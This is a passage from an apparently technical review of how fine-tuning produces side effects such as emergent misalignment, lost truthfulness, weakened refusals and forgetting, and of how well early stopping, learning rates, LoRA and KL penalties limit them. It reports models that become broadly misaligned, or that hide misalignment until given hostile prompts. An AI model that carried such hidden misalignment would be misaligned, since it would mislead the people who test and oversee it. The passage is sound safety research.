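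The right time to stop depends on which side effect is monitored. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested their models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The second DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run was safe on the alignment questions until step 36, but its last safe checkpoint on TruthfulQA was step 3, when it had learned 5.9% of the task. A developer who monitored only the alignment questions would have kept a model that had already become less truthful. Across all models, 13 runs lost truthfulness and 7 lost alignment, but only 5 lost both. Early stopping preserved truthfulness in 11 of the 13 runs, with an average of 99% of the task learned.

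GPT-4o's refusals barely changed after training on insecure code at the default learning rate. It refused 98.1% of harmful requests in one test, compared with 99.0% for the version trained on secure code. But its accuracy on a test of deception was 26.9%, compared with 50.0% for the secure-code version.

Early stopping can also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two early-stopped models hostile system prompts. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to its secure-code twin (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time under three hostile or code-related prompts, close to the fully trained model (52% to 53%) and far above its secure-code twin (21% to 27%). The Qwen model had apparently learned much of the broad misalignment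 before training stopped, but did not show it under ordinary prompts. This resembles the hidden misalignment that Soligo and colleagues found under a weak KL penalty.

### When the side effect comes with the task

With medical advice, however, models became misaligned before they had finished learning the task. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the alignment questions. The last safe checkpoints came at steps 1 to 4, after an average of 38.6% of the eventual fall in training loss. One model had no safe checkpoint, and none was still safe after 90% of that fall.

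Seven of the 12 models also became less truthful. Schreiber and Goldstein report that early stopping avoided this in 67% of cases with at least 90% of the learning done. That figure is four out of six models and excludes a seventh that had no safe checkpoint. Including it lowers the rate to four out of seven, or 57%. Early stopping could never avoid the broader misalignment at that level of learning.

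They attribute the difference to how closely the training data relates in meaning to the test questions. Medical advice that endangers patients is directly related to questions about harm, whereas insecure code is only distantly related. The explanation is plausible, but they compared only two training domains and measured learning differently in each, using a test of the trained skill for code and the training loss for medicine. The loss can keep falling after a model has mastered a skill, so a model that has reached half of the total loss reduction may already give bad medical advice most of the time. The medical results may therefore understate how much early stopping can help.

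The medical results agree with Soligo and colleagues' finding that a model trained on bad medical advice reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. If broad misalignment is the easiest way to fit such data, it should appear early, and early stopping can't prevent it without also preventing much of the learning.

#### Training loss as the measure of learning

Zhang and colleagues also measured learning by the loss on the training data. In most of their runs, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as this loss fell.

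The schedule experiment mentioned earlier fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the learning rate gradually, restarted it at intervals or moved it up and down in cycles. The runs were then searched for pairs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest such advantage shrank as more answers were evaluated, so most of it was probably sampling noise.

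This compares runs that learned the task equally well, but only on one dataset and with LoRA training. The schedules mainly changed how the learning rate varied during a run, so a much lower rate throughout could still help.

The difference from the insecure-code results may come from the data or from how overtraining was measured. If DeepSeek-V3.1's loss kept falling after its insecure-code score peaked at step 8, the later steps could look like overtraining by the task score but ordinary learning by the loss. The right measure depends on the developer's goal, and a developer who needs the skill rather than the lowest possible loss gives up nothing by stopping at step 8.

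#### Earlier reports of fast side effects

Older results were less encouraging about early stopping. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a few examples designed to break a chat model's safety training are enough to do so. When the examples are answers to harmful requests, the model is being trained to comply with such requests, so no stopping point can separate learning the task from the side effect. But they also found that fine-tuning on ordinary datasets can weaken refusals, and in that case a good stopping point might exist.

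*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qi and colleagues found the number of passes over the data made little difference to how often the model complied with harmful requests. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. They say that at a high rate the damage happens early and persists, so fewer passes don't help. In their experiments at a lower rate, the share of unsafe answers fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, apparently over the course of training, while usefulness stayed similar.

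However, more training does not always help at ordinary learning rates. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters quickly became less safe with further passes of standard fine-tuning on harmful, maths and coding data. A fourth-power law of safety loss, discussed below with sensitive directions, predicts that safety declines slowly at first and then rapidly.

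In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) found that catastrophic forgetting increased nearly linearly with how well a model learned the new task with LoRA. Forgetting also grew as a power law in the number of training steps. Early stopping therefore reduces forgetting only by reducing how well the model learns the new task, the same tradeoff seen for bad advice in the experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues. Kalajdzievski concludes that early stopping does not avoid forgetting.

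### Small learning rates and general ability

More recent work suggests that the line depends on the learning rate. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations based on patient notes. They compared learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. For each run, they chose the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score and then measured its general ability on instruction following, school maths and programming.

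| Model | MedCalc, small rate | MedCalc, large rate | General ability, small rate | General ability, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| Average | 53.4% | 55.8% | 69.2% | 38.1% |

Gemma learned the task slightly better at the small rate and scored 41 points higher on general ability, so learning less can't explain the difference. The two Qwen models learned less at the small rate, scoring 5 and 3 points lower on the task. A fully fair comparison would use an earlier checkpoint from the large-rate run, when it had just reached the small-rate model's MedCalc score. Choosing the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score may have selected a late one that had lost general ability for a small final gain on the task.

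Lin and colleagues also tried a distance penalty at the large rate. It gave averages of 55.5% on MedCalc and 39.5% on general ability, almost the same as no penalty. Averaging the original weights with those trained at the large rate gave 40.1% and 64.4%, which is worse on both than ordinary training at the small rate. This suggests that the small steps took the model somewhere different, because moving it back should have worked better if the large steps had only carried it too far along the same path. Step size would not make this difference in a linear model. However, Lin and colleagues tried only one averaging setup and don't report distances between the weights.

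#### Why small steps might forget less

Their theoretical analysis compares models at a fixed gain G on the new task. With s for the size of each step in the model's output probabilities, they prove, under several assumptions, that

forgetting ≤ k₁G + k₂G²s

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps lower the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the bound allows some forgetting even with very small steps. It is also only an upper limit. It guarantees that small steps can't do more than a certain amount of damage, but not that large steps actually do more.

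Both constants depend mainly on "hard" tokens, which the model gives a low probability before training. A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. This size is 0.99 when the probability is 1% and 0.05 when it is 95%. A few unfamiliar terms can therefore change the weights more than many familiar words.

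This would explain an exception in a second task, judging how well a product matches a shopping query. The small learning rate was clearly better when the training answers included written-out reasoning, but the larger rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ did about as well when the answers contained only the final label, and therefore few hard tokens.

Lin and colleagues also used the idea to design a remedy that multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where τ is a positive number that falls as the training data becomes easier for the model. Hard tokens get little weight at first and more as the model learns them. At the large learning rate, this raised average general ability from 38.1% to 50.2% but lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8% to 54.2%. Ordinary training at the small rate reached an average general ability of 69.2% with nearly the same MedCalc score, 53.4%.

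In the study, small learning rates did not remove all of the damage, and in some cases the loss in task performance was not negligible. The study did not include larger models because computing resources were limited, and the side effect it measured was loss of ability, not misalignment.

### Optimiser settings and refusals

Kim and colleagues tested whether careful training settings could also preserve refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and on the larger Alpaca set. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each step. When milder settings slowed learning, they trained for more passes over the data, so that models would not seem safe only because they had learned less. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of instruction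 following scored from 1 to 10, and counted answers to harmful requests as unsafe if they contained no refusal phrase.

| Data | Settings | Usefulness | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Standard | 4.46 | 15.96% |
| Dolly | L2 penalty | 3.81 | 14.42% |
| Dolly | Best tuned | 4.89 | 4.62% |
| Alpaca | Standard | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| Alpaca | L2 penalty | 4.13 | 18.46% |
| Alpaca | Best tuned | 4.67 | 8.08% |

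On Dolly, the best settings reduced unsafe answers by 71% without making the model less useful. On Alpaca, they more than halved unsafe answers but lowered usefulness by 0.31 points. The L2 penalty made both models less useful and barely improved safety. Kim and colleagues also found that models farther from the original weights tended to be less safe, so distance seems more useful for predicting the damage than as something to penalise.

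The comparison at equal usefulness is weaker than it looks, because MT-Bench doesn't directly measure what the model learned from Dolly. The original chat model could already follow instructions, so a model that learned little from the new data might score just as well. Kim and colleagues also tested a set of ten examples designed to turn the model into an absolutely obedient assistant. The model gave unsafe answers 45.77% of the time after standard training on these examples and never after training with the best settings, and both versions scored 3.03 for usefulness. They didn't test whether the second version had become obedient, and its complete refusal of harmful requests suggests that it may not have. The usefulness scores are also uncertain, since the paper gives the standard Dolly model 4.46 in one place and 3.88 in another.

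The Dolly models improved less against jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests. The share of successful attacks fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The models' score on harmless prompts that look similar to such attacks dropped from 80.5% to 74.8%. Qwen and Phi models also gave far fewer unsafe answers to plain harmful requests but scored lower on the harmless prompts. Some of the extra safety may therefore come from refusing more requests in general.

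Kim and colleagues also propose a running average of the weights, which they update at every step:

θ_avg ← m θ_avg + (1 − m) θ

With m = 0.25, unsafe answers fell to 2.70% on Dolly and 3.08% on Alpaca. The paper attributes the drop to the average retaining knowledge from the original weights, but the formula doesn't support this. After ten steps, the original weights contribute only 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth, of the average. If each new step instead starts from the average, the formula multiplies the step by 0.75, like a slightly lower learning rate. The method may work, but probably not by keeping the model close to its original weights.

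The choice of data made a larger difference than any of these settings. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another set of ordinary instructions, and it gave no unsafe answers. With 50,000 examples, 0.19% of its answers were unsafe. Both models were at least as useful as the standard Dolly model. ORCA resembled a dataset of safety examples slightly more than Dolly and Alpaca did, but Kim and colleagues consider the similarity too low to explain the result.

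## Updating few parameters: LoRA and its relatives

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains an addition to them with few parameters, whereas distance penalties, small learning rates and early stopping let every weight change. Developers use LoRA mainly because it saves memory, but many also expect a model with few trainable parameters to stay close to the original.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, each of which multiplies a list of activations. LoRA replaces such a matrix, W₀, with

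W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The developer chooses the rank r and the scaling constant α. Training then goes as follows:

1. Freeze W₀.
2. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. Their product is zero, so the model starts out identical to the original.
3. Take gradient steps on A and B only.
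4. Add the finished product (α/r)BA to W₀, which gives a matrix of the original size.

W₀ has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the number in W₀.

Rank-16 adapters on all the attention and feedforward matrices of Llama-2-7B have about 40 million trainable entries. That is a small share of the model's size but far more than the 1.8 million targets estimated earlier for the insecure-code dataset. LoRA therefore still leaves many ways to fit such data, and some of them may have side effects.

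### What the rank limits

The product BA is a sum of r components. Each component responds to one direction in the activations and changes the matrix's output along one direction. The rank r therefore limits how many directions the update to each matrix can use.

LoRA's rank doesn't limit the size of the update, because multiplying B by 10 makes the update ten times as large at the same rank. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the size depends mainly on α. The adapters in *An Emergent Mirage* use very different settings. The rank-1 adapter has α = 256 and the rank-32 adapter has α = 64, so under the usual rule α/r, the product BA is multiplied by 256 in the rank-1 adapter and by 2 in the rank-32 adapter.

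The rank also doesn't determine the update's direction. The two weights in the earlier example form a matrix with one row and two columns, and every update to such a matrix has rank 1. LoRA with rank 1 therefore allows both the update (1, 0), which changes the off-target output, and the update (1, −0.75), which doesn't.

### Why few parameters can have the same overlap

Malladi and colleagues explain why LoRA often trains a model much as full fine-tuning does. Let G(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the output on input x with respect to the entries of W. While B is still zero, changing A has no effect on the output, so only B matters on the first step. The derivative with respect to B is (α/r)G(x)Aᵀ, which is G(x) multiplied by a random matrix. For this weight matrix, the kernel that links an edit on x to spillover on x′ is then

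K_LoRA(x′, x) = (α/r)² ⟨G(x′)Aᵀ, G(x)Aᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Full fine-tuning has the kernel ⟨G(x′), G(x)⟩.

By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection to enough dimensions approximately preserves the dot products within any fixed set of vectors, up to a constant factor. LoRA's kernel is therefore close to a multiple of the original kernel, so the ratio of spillover to edit stays nearly the same. The theorem is about pairs of examples from the fine-tuning task, but the lemma holds for any fixed set of inputs, so the same reasoning applies to pairs of a training example and an off-target input.

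The argument has four conditions:

- Full fine-tuning must be lazy on the task.
- Training must use plain gradient descent.
- The task must come with a suitable prompt, because otherwise the first condition usually fails.
- The rank must be large enough for the lemma to hold.

Malladi and colleagues also checked that the two methods performed similarly on several tasks. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) gives a related result for a linear model, in which the two kernels differ, with high probability, only by a constant factor in one of two components. *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (2024) notes that the kernel picture applies mainly when there are few training examples, and studies cases where it does not hold.

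The projection is less accurate at low rank, but this doesn't remove overlap on average. Two perpendicular activation vectors have no overlap under full fine-tuning. After a random projection to r dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√r in size, which is 0.25 at rank 16 and 1 at rank 1. The sign is random, so the errors partly cancel across the model's matrices.

In the two-weight example, A is a row of two random numbers and B is a single number. Suppose, for simplicity, that only B changes during training. Because of the low rank, the spillover then depends on the random values in A. If A is (1, −0.75), LoRA makes the full edit with no spillover. If A is (1, 0.75), the off-target output changes by 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.2, twice as much as under full fine-tuning.

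### The evidence that LoRA forgets less

The best-known evidence for LoRA comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B, now an old model, on code and mathematics. For each subject they used both raw text (up to 20 billion tokens) and question-answer pairs (73 to 103 million tokens, repeated up to 16 times). They searched for the best learning rate for each method and tried LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

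The study measured learning with programming and school maths problems. It measured forgetting by the average accuracy on three older tasks, the same commonsense and science tests that the study of Laplace-regularised LoRA later used.

| Training data | Best task score, full fine-tuning | Best task score, LoRA rank 256 | Older tasks, full fine-tuning | Older tasks, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
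| Code, question-answer pairs | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Maths, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Maths, question-answer pairs | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

The two halves of a row in the table don't always describe the same checkpoint, so the table doesn't show whether LoRA forgets less when it learns the task equally well. To check this, Biderman and colleagues plotted learning against forgetting throughout training. On code, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at the same programming score. On raw maths text, the curves roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning reached much higher scores without forgetting more. On maths questions, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. They conclude that LoRA can be preferable for code and full fine-tuning for maths.

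Models trained with lower LoRA ranks forgot less but also learned less. After four passes over the coding questions, the programming score was 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. LoRA also caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

A more recent experiment shows that forgetting alone can be a misleading measure. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older language model, on several tasks in a row. Accuracy on the three earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But average accuracy at the end was still higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%). If there were four tasks in total, average accuracy just after learning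 each task must have been about 79% with full fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA, so the LoRA model had much less to forget.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal task learning

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, compared the two methods at points where the model had learned almost exactly the same amount with each. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice questions from four collections and trained it on the ones it got wrong. Then they counted how many of those it learned and how many of the rest it forgot. The LoRA adapters had rank 16 and acted on the attention layers.

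| Questions | Learned, full fine-tuning | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full fine-tuning | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 24.8% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 20.1% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 27.1% | 27.4% | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 32.1% | 32.1% | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 31.6% | 31.6% | 19.8% | 19.9% |

Across all four collections, the model learned 549 questions and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with LoRA. In this experiment, training fewer parameters did not reduce forgetting.

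The experiment covers only one small model and used plain gradient descent, which gave an unusually poor trade-off between learning and forgetting. When Yang and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning with Adam, the model learned 95.4% of the new MMLU questions and forgot 23.1% of the old ones. On MedQA, it learned all the new questions and forgot 31.9% of the old ones. With plain gradient descent, it had learned only 27.1% of the new MedQA questions and forgotten more of the old ones. They did not repeat the LoRA comparison with Adam, the optimizer most developers use.

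Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Biderman and colleagues. Yang and colleagues trained on a few hundred questions with one-letter answers, using plain gradient descent. These conditions favour the kernel argument, which predicts that LoRA will behave like full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues trained for much longer on much more data, and the updates from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical LoRA adapters. A low-rank adapter can't reproduce such an update, so it must reach a different solution. The LoRA models forgot less than fully fine-tuned models with the same programming score, but not less than those with the same maths score.

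Learning rates may explain part of the remaining difference. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the learning rate that was best for learning, which may not be the best for avoiding forgetting. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces their result when it chooses the learning rate the same way. When its experiments included lower learning rates, there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimiser as the original training. Part of LoRA's apparent advantage may therefore have come from gentler training rather than from low rank.

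*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports instead that LoRA forgets less even when both methods perform equally well on the new task, and attributes the difference to the methods themselves. The findings may again differ because the studies didn't search equally wide ranges of learning rates, so equal task scores alone don't guarantee a fair comparison.

### Where LoRA puts its changes

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* also introduced the term "intruder dimensions" for strong singular directions of a fine-tuned weight matrix that resemble none of the original matrix's singular directions. A simple calculation shows why they are typical of LoRA. If an update of length 1 has a single component, that component has strength 1, but if the update is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions of a matrix, each component has strength 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. The single component can stand out among the original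 directions, while the 4,096 weak ones adjust them slightly.

An intruder dimension isn't necessarily harmful, because it changes the output only to the extent that the input's activations point along it. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given activation vector, so it would affect most inputs weakly. An intruder dimension would affect many inputs if it lay along a direction that their activations share.

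In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) analysed when a LoRA update disturbs the original model. They simplified a language model to one attention head with the same weights in every layer. Each token is a point on a sphere, and the points move closer together as they pass through the layers. In the simplest case, they all end up at u₁, the direction that the attention head's value matrix V stretches most. Adding an adapter can move this cluster, and Koubbi and colleagues use the movement as a stand-in for forgetting.

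For symmetric matrices, they prove that the points still gather in one cluster near the old one if

gap + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖E‖

The cluster moves by at most about (2‖b‖ + ‖E‖)/(gap + a), where the gap is the difference between the two largest stretching factors of V, a is the adapter's effect along u₁, b is how much the adapter turns u₁ towards other directions, and E is its effect among those other directions.

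The effect of direction can be calculated in a two-dimensional case with a gap of 1 and an update of length 0.3. The cluster doesn't move if the whole update acts along u₁, but it turns by about 11 degrees if the update only mixes u₁ with the other direction. With a gap of 0.2, the same mixing update turns the cluster by about 32 degrees, and the result's condition no longer holds.

#### Random and trained adapters

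Koubbi and colleagues also prove that a threshold exists for random adapters that differ from layer to layer. Well below the threshold, the adapters' effects average out as the text passes through the network, but near it they accumulate. To test this, they added random matrices of ranks 4 to 256 to Qwen3-0.6B. The model's loss on a general dataset rose sharply beyond a certain update length, which was the same for every rank.

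For trained adapters, the length still mattered, but so did the rank. The researchers suggest that training favours sensitive directions. Trained adapters responded more strongly than random ones to the leading direction of the original value matrix, and at ranks 8 and 32 this alignment grew during training.

They interpret the alignment as interference with the model's main features, but their measure depends only on which inputs an adapter responds to, not on how it changes the output. It therefore can't distinguish a from b in the condition above, and a positive value of a makes the cluster more stable. The alignment shows that the directions learned in training aren't random, but not that they cause forgetting.

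According to a second theorem, an adapter can leave the early layers almost unchanged while its effect grows in later ones. Koubbi and colleagues compared hidden representations of the adapted and original Qwen models. The first layer to differ by more than 20% was around layer 28 early in training and around layer 16 at the end. A small difference in the first half of a network is therefore weak evidence about the answers it produces.

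### Emergent misalignment with very small adapters

Limiting the number of trainable parameters does not necessarily prevent broad changes in behavior. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. On one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 trainable entries, about a millionth of the number of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model.

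Turner and colleagues' new datasets produced misaligned models whose answers were coherent 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, so the models weren't simply broken. Broad misalignment also appeared in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, in three model families, and under full fine-tuning. The researchers found an abrupt change during training that coincided with the adapter learning the directions needed for misalignment. One component per matrix is evidently enough for broad misalignment if it has the right direction and is large enough.

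#### Whether a higher rank makes misalignment worse

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) found that misalignment increased with LoRA rank. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which accepts images as well as text, on photographs of faces paired with questions and racially stereotyped answers. They then tested it on 250 questions about unrelated images and 150 text-only questions. Another model scored each answer's misalignment from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question.

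| LoRA rank | Mean score, image questions | Mean score, text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |
| 256 | 71.4 | – |

These are average severity scores, not the share of misaligned answers, and taking the worst of three raises them. The original model scored 1.4 on the image questions. The figure for rank 8 is slightly doubtful, because the paper gives the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different model trained on data that was only 10% harmful.

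The trend may reflect how much each model learned rather than its rank. Gulati and Raval trained every model for one pass over 1,500 examples with the same learning rate, and set α equal to the rank. Adam's first step changes every entry of B by about the same amount, so each of the r components contributes a similar amount to the change in output. LoRA scales the total by α/r, which makes the change roughly proportional to r × α/r = α. Because α rose from 8 to 128 along with the rank, the rank-128 model initially learned about 16 times as fast as the rank-8 model, which may have been undertrained.

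The levelling off between ranks 128 and 256 also fits this explanation, since both models may have learned most of the task by the end of training. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have to train the low-rank models longer, or with a larger α, until they gave stereotyped answers about faces as often as the high-rank models.

Other experiments give little reason to think that high rank is harmful in itself. Turner and colleagues' rank-1 result shows that low rank isn't safe. In Feng and colleagues' subliminal learning experiments, the trend reversed when they used no penalty. Schreiber and Goldstein kept the rank fixed in their early-stopping experiments, and the same adapter could be safe or misaligned depending on how long they trained it.

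### Choosing which weights to train

LoRA restricts training without regard to which changes cause side effects. Other methods choose the trainable weights deliberately. Yang and colleagues' Collaborative Parameter Learning (CPL) does this separately for every weight. Let L_new be the loss on the new questions and L_old the loss on the questions the model already answers correctly. For weight j, the method computes

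s_j = (∂L_old/∂θ_j) × (∂L_new/∂θ_j)

A small gradient step on the new questions changes the old loss by about −η Σ s_j. Updating a weight with a negative s_j raises the old loss, so CPL freezes those weights and trains only the rest, usually 25% to 50% of the total.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, CPL learned 168 new MMLU questions, as many as full fine-tuning, but forgot none of the old ones, while full fine-tuning forgot 188. On ARC Challenge, CPL learned 163 questions, compared with 104 for full fine-tuning, and again forgot none. The LoRA adapters trained far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning but forgot about as much, so which weights are trained matters more here than how many. Elastic weight consolidation did slightly worse than LoRA on MMLU, forgetting 20.3% of the old questions and learning 24.2% of the new ones.

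The zero-forgetting result applies only to the old questions that CPL used to choose the weights, so Yang and colleagues also set aside some old questions.

| Old questions set aside | Forgotten, full fine-tuning | Forgotten, CPL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.0% | 10.9% |
| MedQA | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 22.8% | 4.4% |

CPL learned at least as many new questions as full fine-tuning in all four cases, so its improvement didn't come from learning less of the task. But the old questions that guided it came from the same collections as those set aside. A developer who wants to preserve refusals would need data on refusals, as with importance-weighted penalties. CPL also prevents only changes that raise the loss on the old questions, so a model can still become more confident in its old answers, which counts as spillover.

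#### Choosing the layers

Another approach is to train only some of the layers. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) placed LoRA adapters either on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B or only on an early, middle or late quarter of them. They taught the model five kinds of invented material: new words, facts, rules of behaviour, causal rules and procedures.

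For each, they measured whether the model had learned the material, applied it in new situations where it should, and withheld it in similar situations where it shouldn't. The table shows three of the five kinds, with the result for all layers first and for the selected quarter second.

| Material and selected layers | Learned | Applied to new cases | Withheld correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words, early layers | 99.7% / 97.2% | 84.9% / 40.6% | 39.7% / 68.0% |
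| Rules of behaviour, middle layers | 94.0% / 88.0% | 94.2% / 90.4% | 89.6% / 85.8% |
| Causal rules, middle layers | 100% / 98.5% | 80.2% / 68.0% | 50.0% / 50.0% |

For new words, training only the early layers nearly matched full-depth training on direct questions and greatly reduced false applications. But it halved useful generalisation, so the model had probably learned a narrower version of the task. For rules of behaviour and causal rules, training only the early layers did not make the model better at withholding a rule where it didn't apply.

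For facts, training only the late layers improved correct withholding by 23.8 points but reduced the share of facts learned from 89.6% to 52.1%. Some of the apparent restraint was excessive caution. After late-layer training on procedures, the model wrongly rejected 8.3% of complete procedures as incomplete.

These differences don't come only from the number of trainable parameters. Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment with rank 32 on a quarter of the layers, which gives about as many parameters as rank 8 on all of them, and the main patterns remained. Several of these patterns also appeared in other models. For example, in all five models tested, late layers were better than early ones for applying facts to new cases. This agrees with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that, for the same amount of learning, the choice of layers changed how much unsafe advice spread.

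However, the situations where the model should withhold what it had learned closely resembled the training material. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not test unrelated abilities or refusals, and they note that localised training might just move the side effects elsewhere.

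## Limiting the change in behaviour instead of the change in weights

The remedies so far restrict how the weights change, in the hope that behaviour stays the same. A KL penalty restricts the change in behaviour directly. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives the standard form, in which training minimises

L(θ) + λ E[ KL( p_θ(·|x) ‖ p_θ₀(·|x) ) ]

Here p_θ and p_θ₀ are the output probabilities of the fine-tuned model and the original model, and the average is over a set of inputs x.

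At each training step, the original model and the model being fine-tuned process the same input, and the penalty compares their probabilities for the next token at every position. Kaczér and colleagues point out that this takes little extra memory with LoRA, because switching off the adapter gives back the original model.

### How KL divergence relates to distance in weights

The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ from elastic weight consolidation, where F is the Fisher matrix, approximates the KL divergence that a small update Δ causes. It is a squared distance that counts changes more in directions that affect the outputs more. Suppose a model answers yes or no with probability 0.5 each. Raising its first weight by 1 raises the score for "yes" by 10, and raising its second by 1 raises the score by 0.1. The Fisher entry for each weight is 0.5 × 0.5 times the square of its effect, which gives 25 and 0.0025. Changing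 the first weight by 0.01 therefore causes a KL divergence of 0.00125, while the same change to the second causes one of 0.000000125. A KL penalty thus allows long steps in directions that hardly affect the outputs.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes elastic weight consolidation as an approximation to minimising KL divergence. But that method measures each weight's importance only at the original weights. A KL penalty compares the fine-tuned model's outputs with the original model's throughout training, so it accounts for weight changes whose effects cancel out and stays accurate after a long update. However, it requires running the original model on the inputs at every step.

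### The inputs decide what the penalty protects

The earlier two-weight example shows how much the effect of limiting the change in behaviour depends on the inputs used to measure that change. Fine-tuning should raise the output on x = (1, 0) by 1 without changing the output on x′ = (0.6, 0.8). The outputs are plain numbers, so the squared change in output can stand in for the KL divergence.

If the penalty applies to the training input, training minimises

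(Δ₁ − 1)² + λΔ₁²

The best update is (1/(1 + λ), 0), the same as with a distance penalty, so the ratio of spillover to edit stays at 0.6.

If the penalty applies to the off-target input, training minimises

(Δ₁ − 1)² + λ(0.6Δ₁ + 0.8Δ₂)²

Both terms are zero at (1, −0.75), whatever the value of λ. This is the harmless update that a distance penalty works against.

But the penalty limits changes only on the inputs it covers. On a third input, (0, 1), ordinary fine-tuning leaves the output unchanged, while the update (1, −0.75) lowers it by 0.75. Like importance weights, a KL penalty can move a side effect to inputs that the developer left out.

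On the training data, the penalty makes the task harder to learn, especially when the original model was unlikely to give the new answer. Suppose training can set the probability of the trained answer to any value, and λ is 0.1. If the original model gave that answer a probability of 10%, the penalised loss is lowest at a probability above 99.9%. If the original probability was one in a million, the loss is lowest at about 69%. A task with three such steps in a row would then succeed only about a third of the time.

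### KL divergence on harmful training data

Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the training data. They fine-tuned the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models with rank-32 LoRA adapters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples.

To measure emergent misalignment, they used Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They measured the trained behaviour in the same way on 30 held-out questions from each dataset.

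The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first number in each cell is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and the second is the share in the trained domain. The model in the last column was trained without a KL penalty, on the harmful data plus 5% ordinary, harmless examples.

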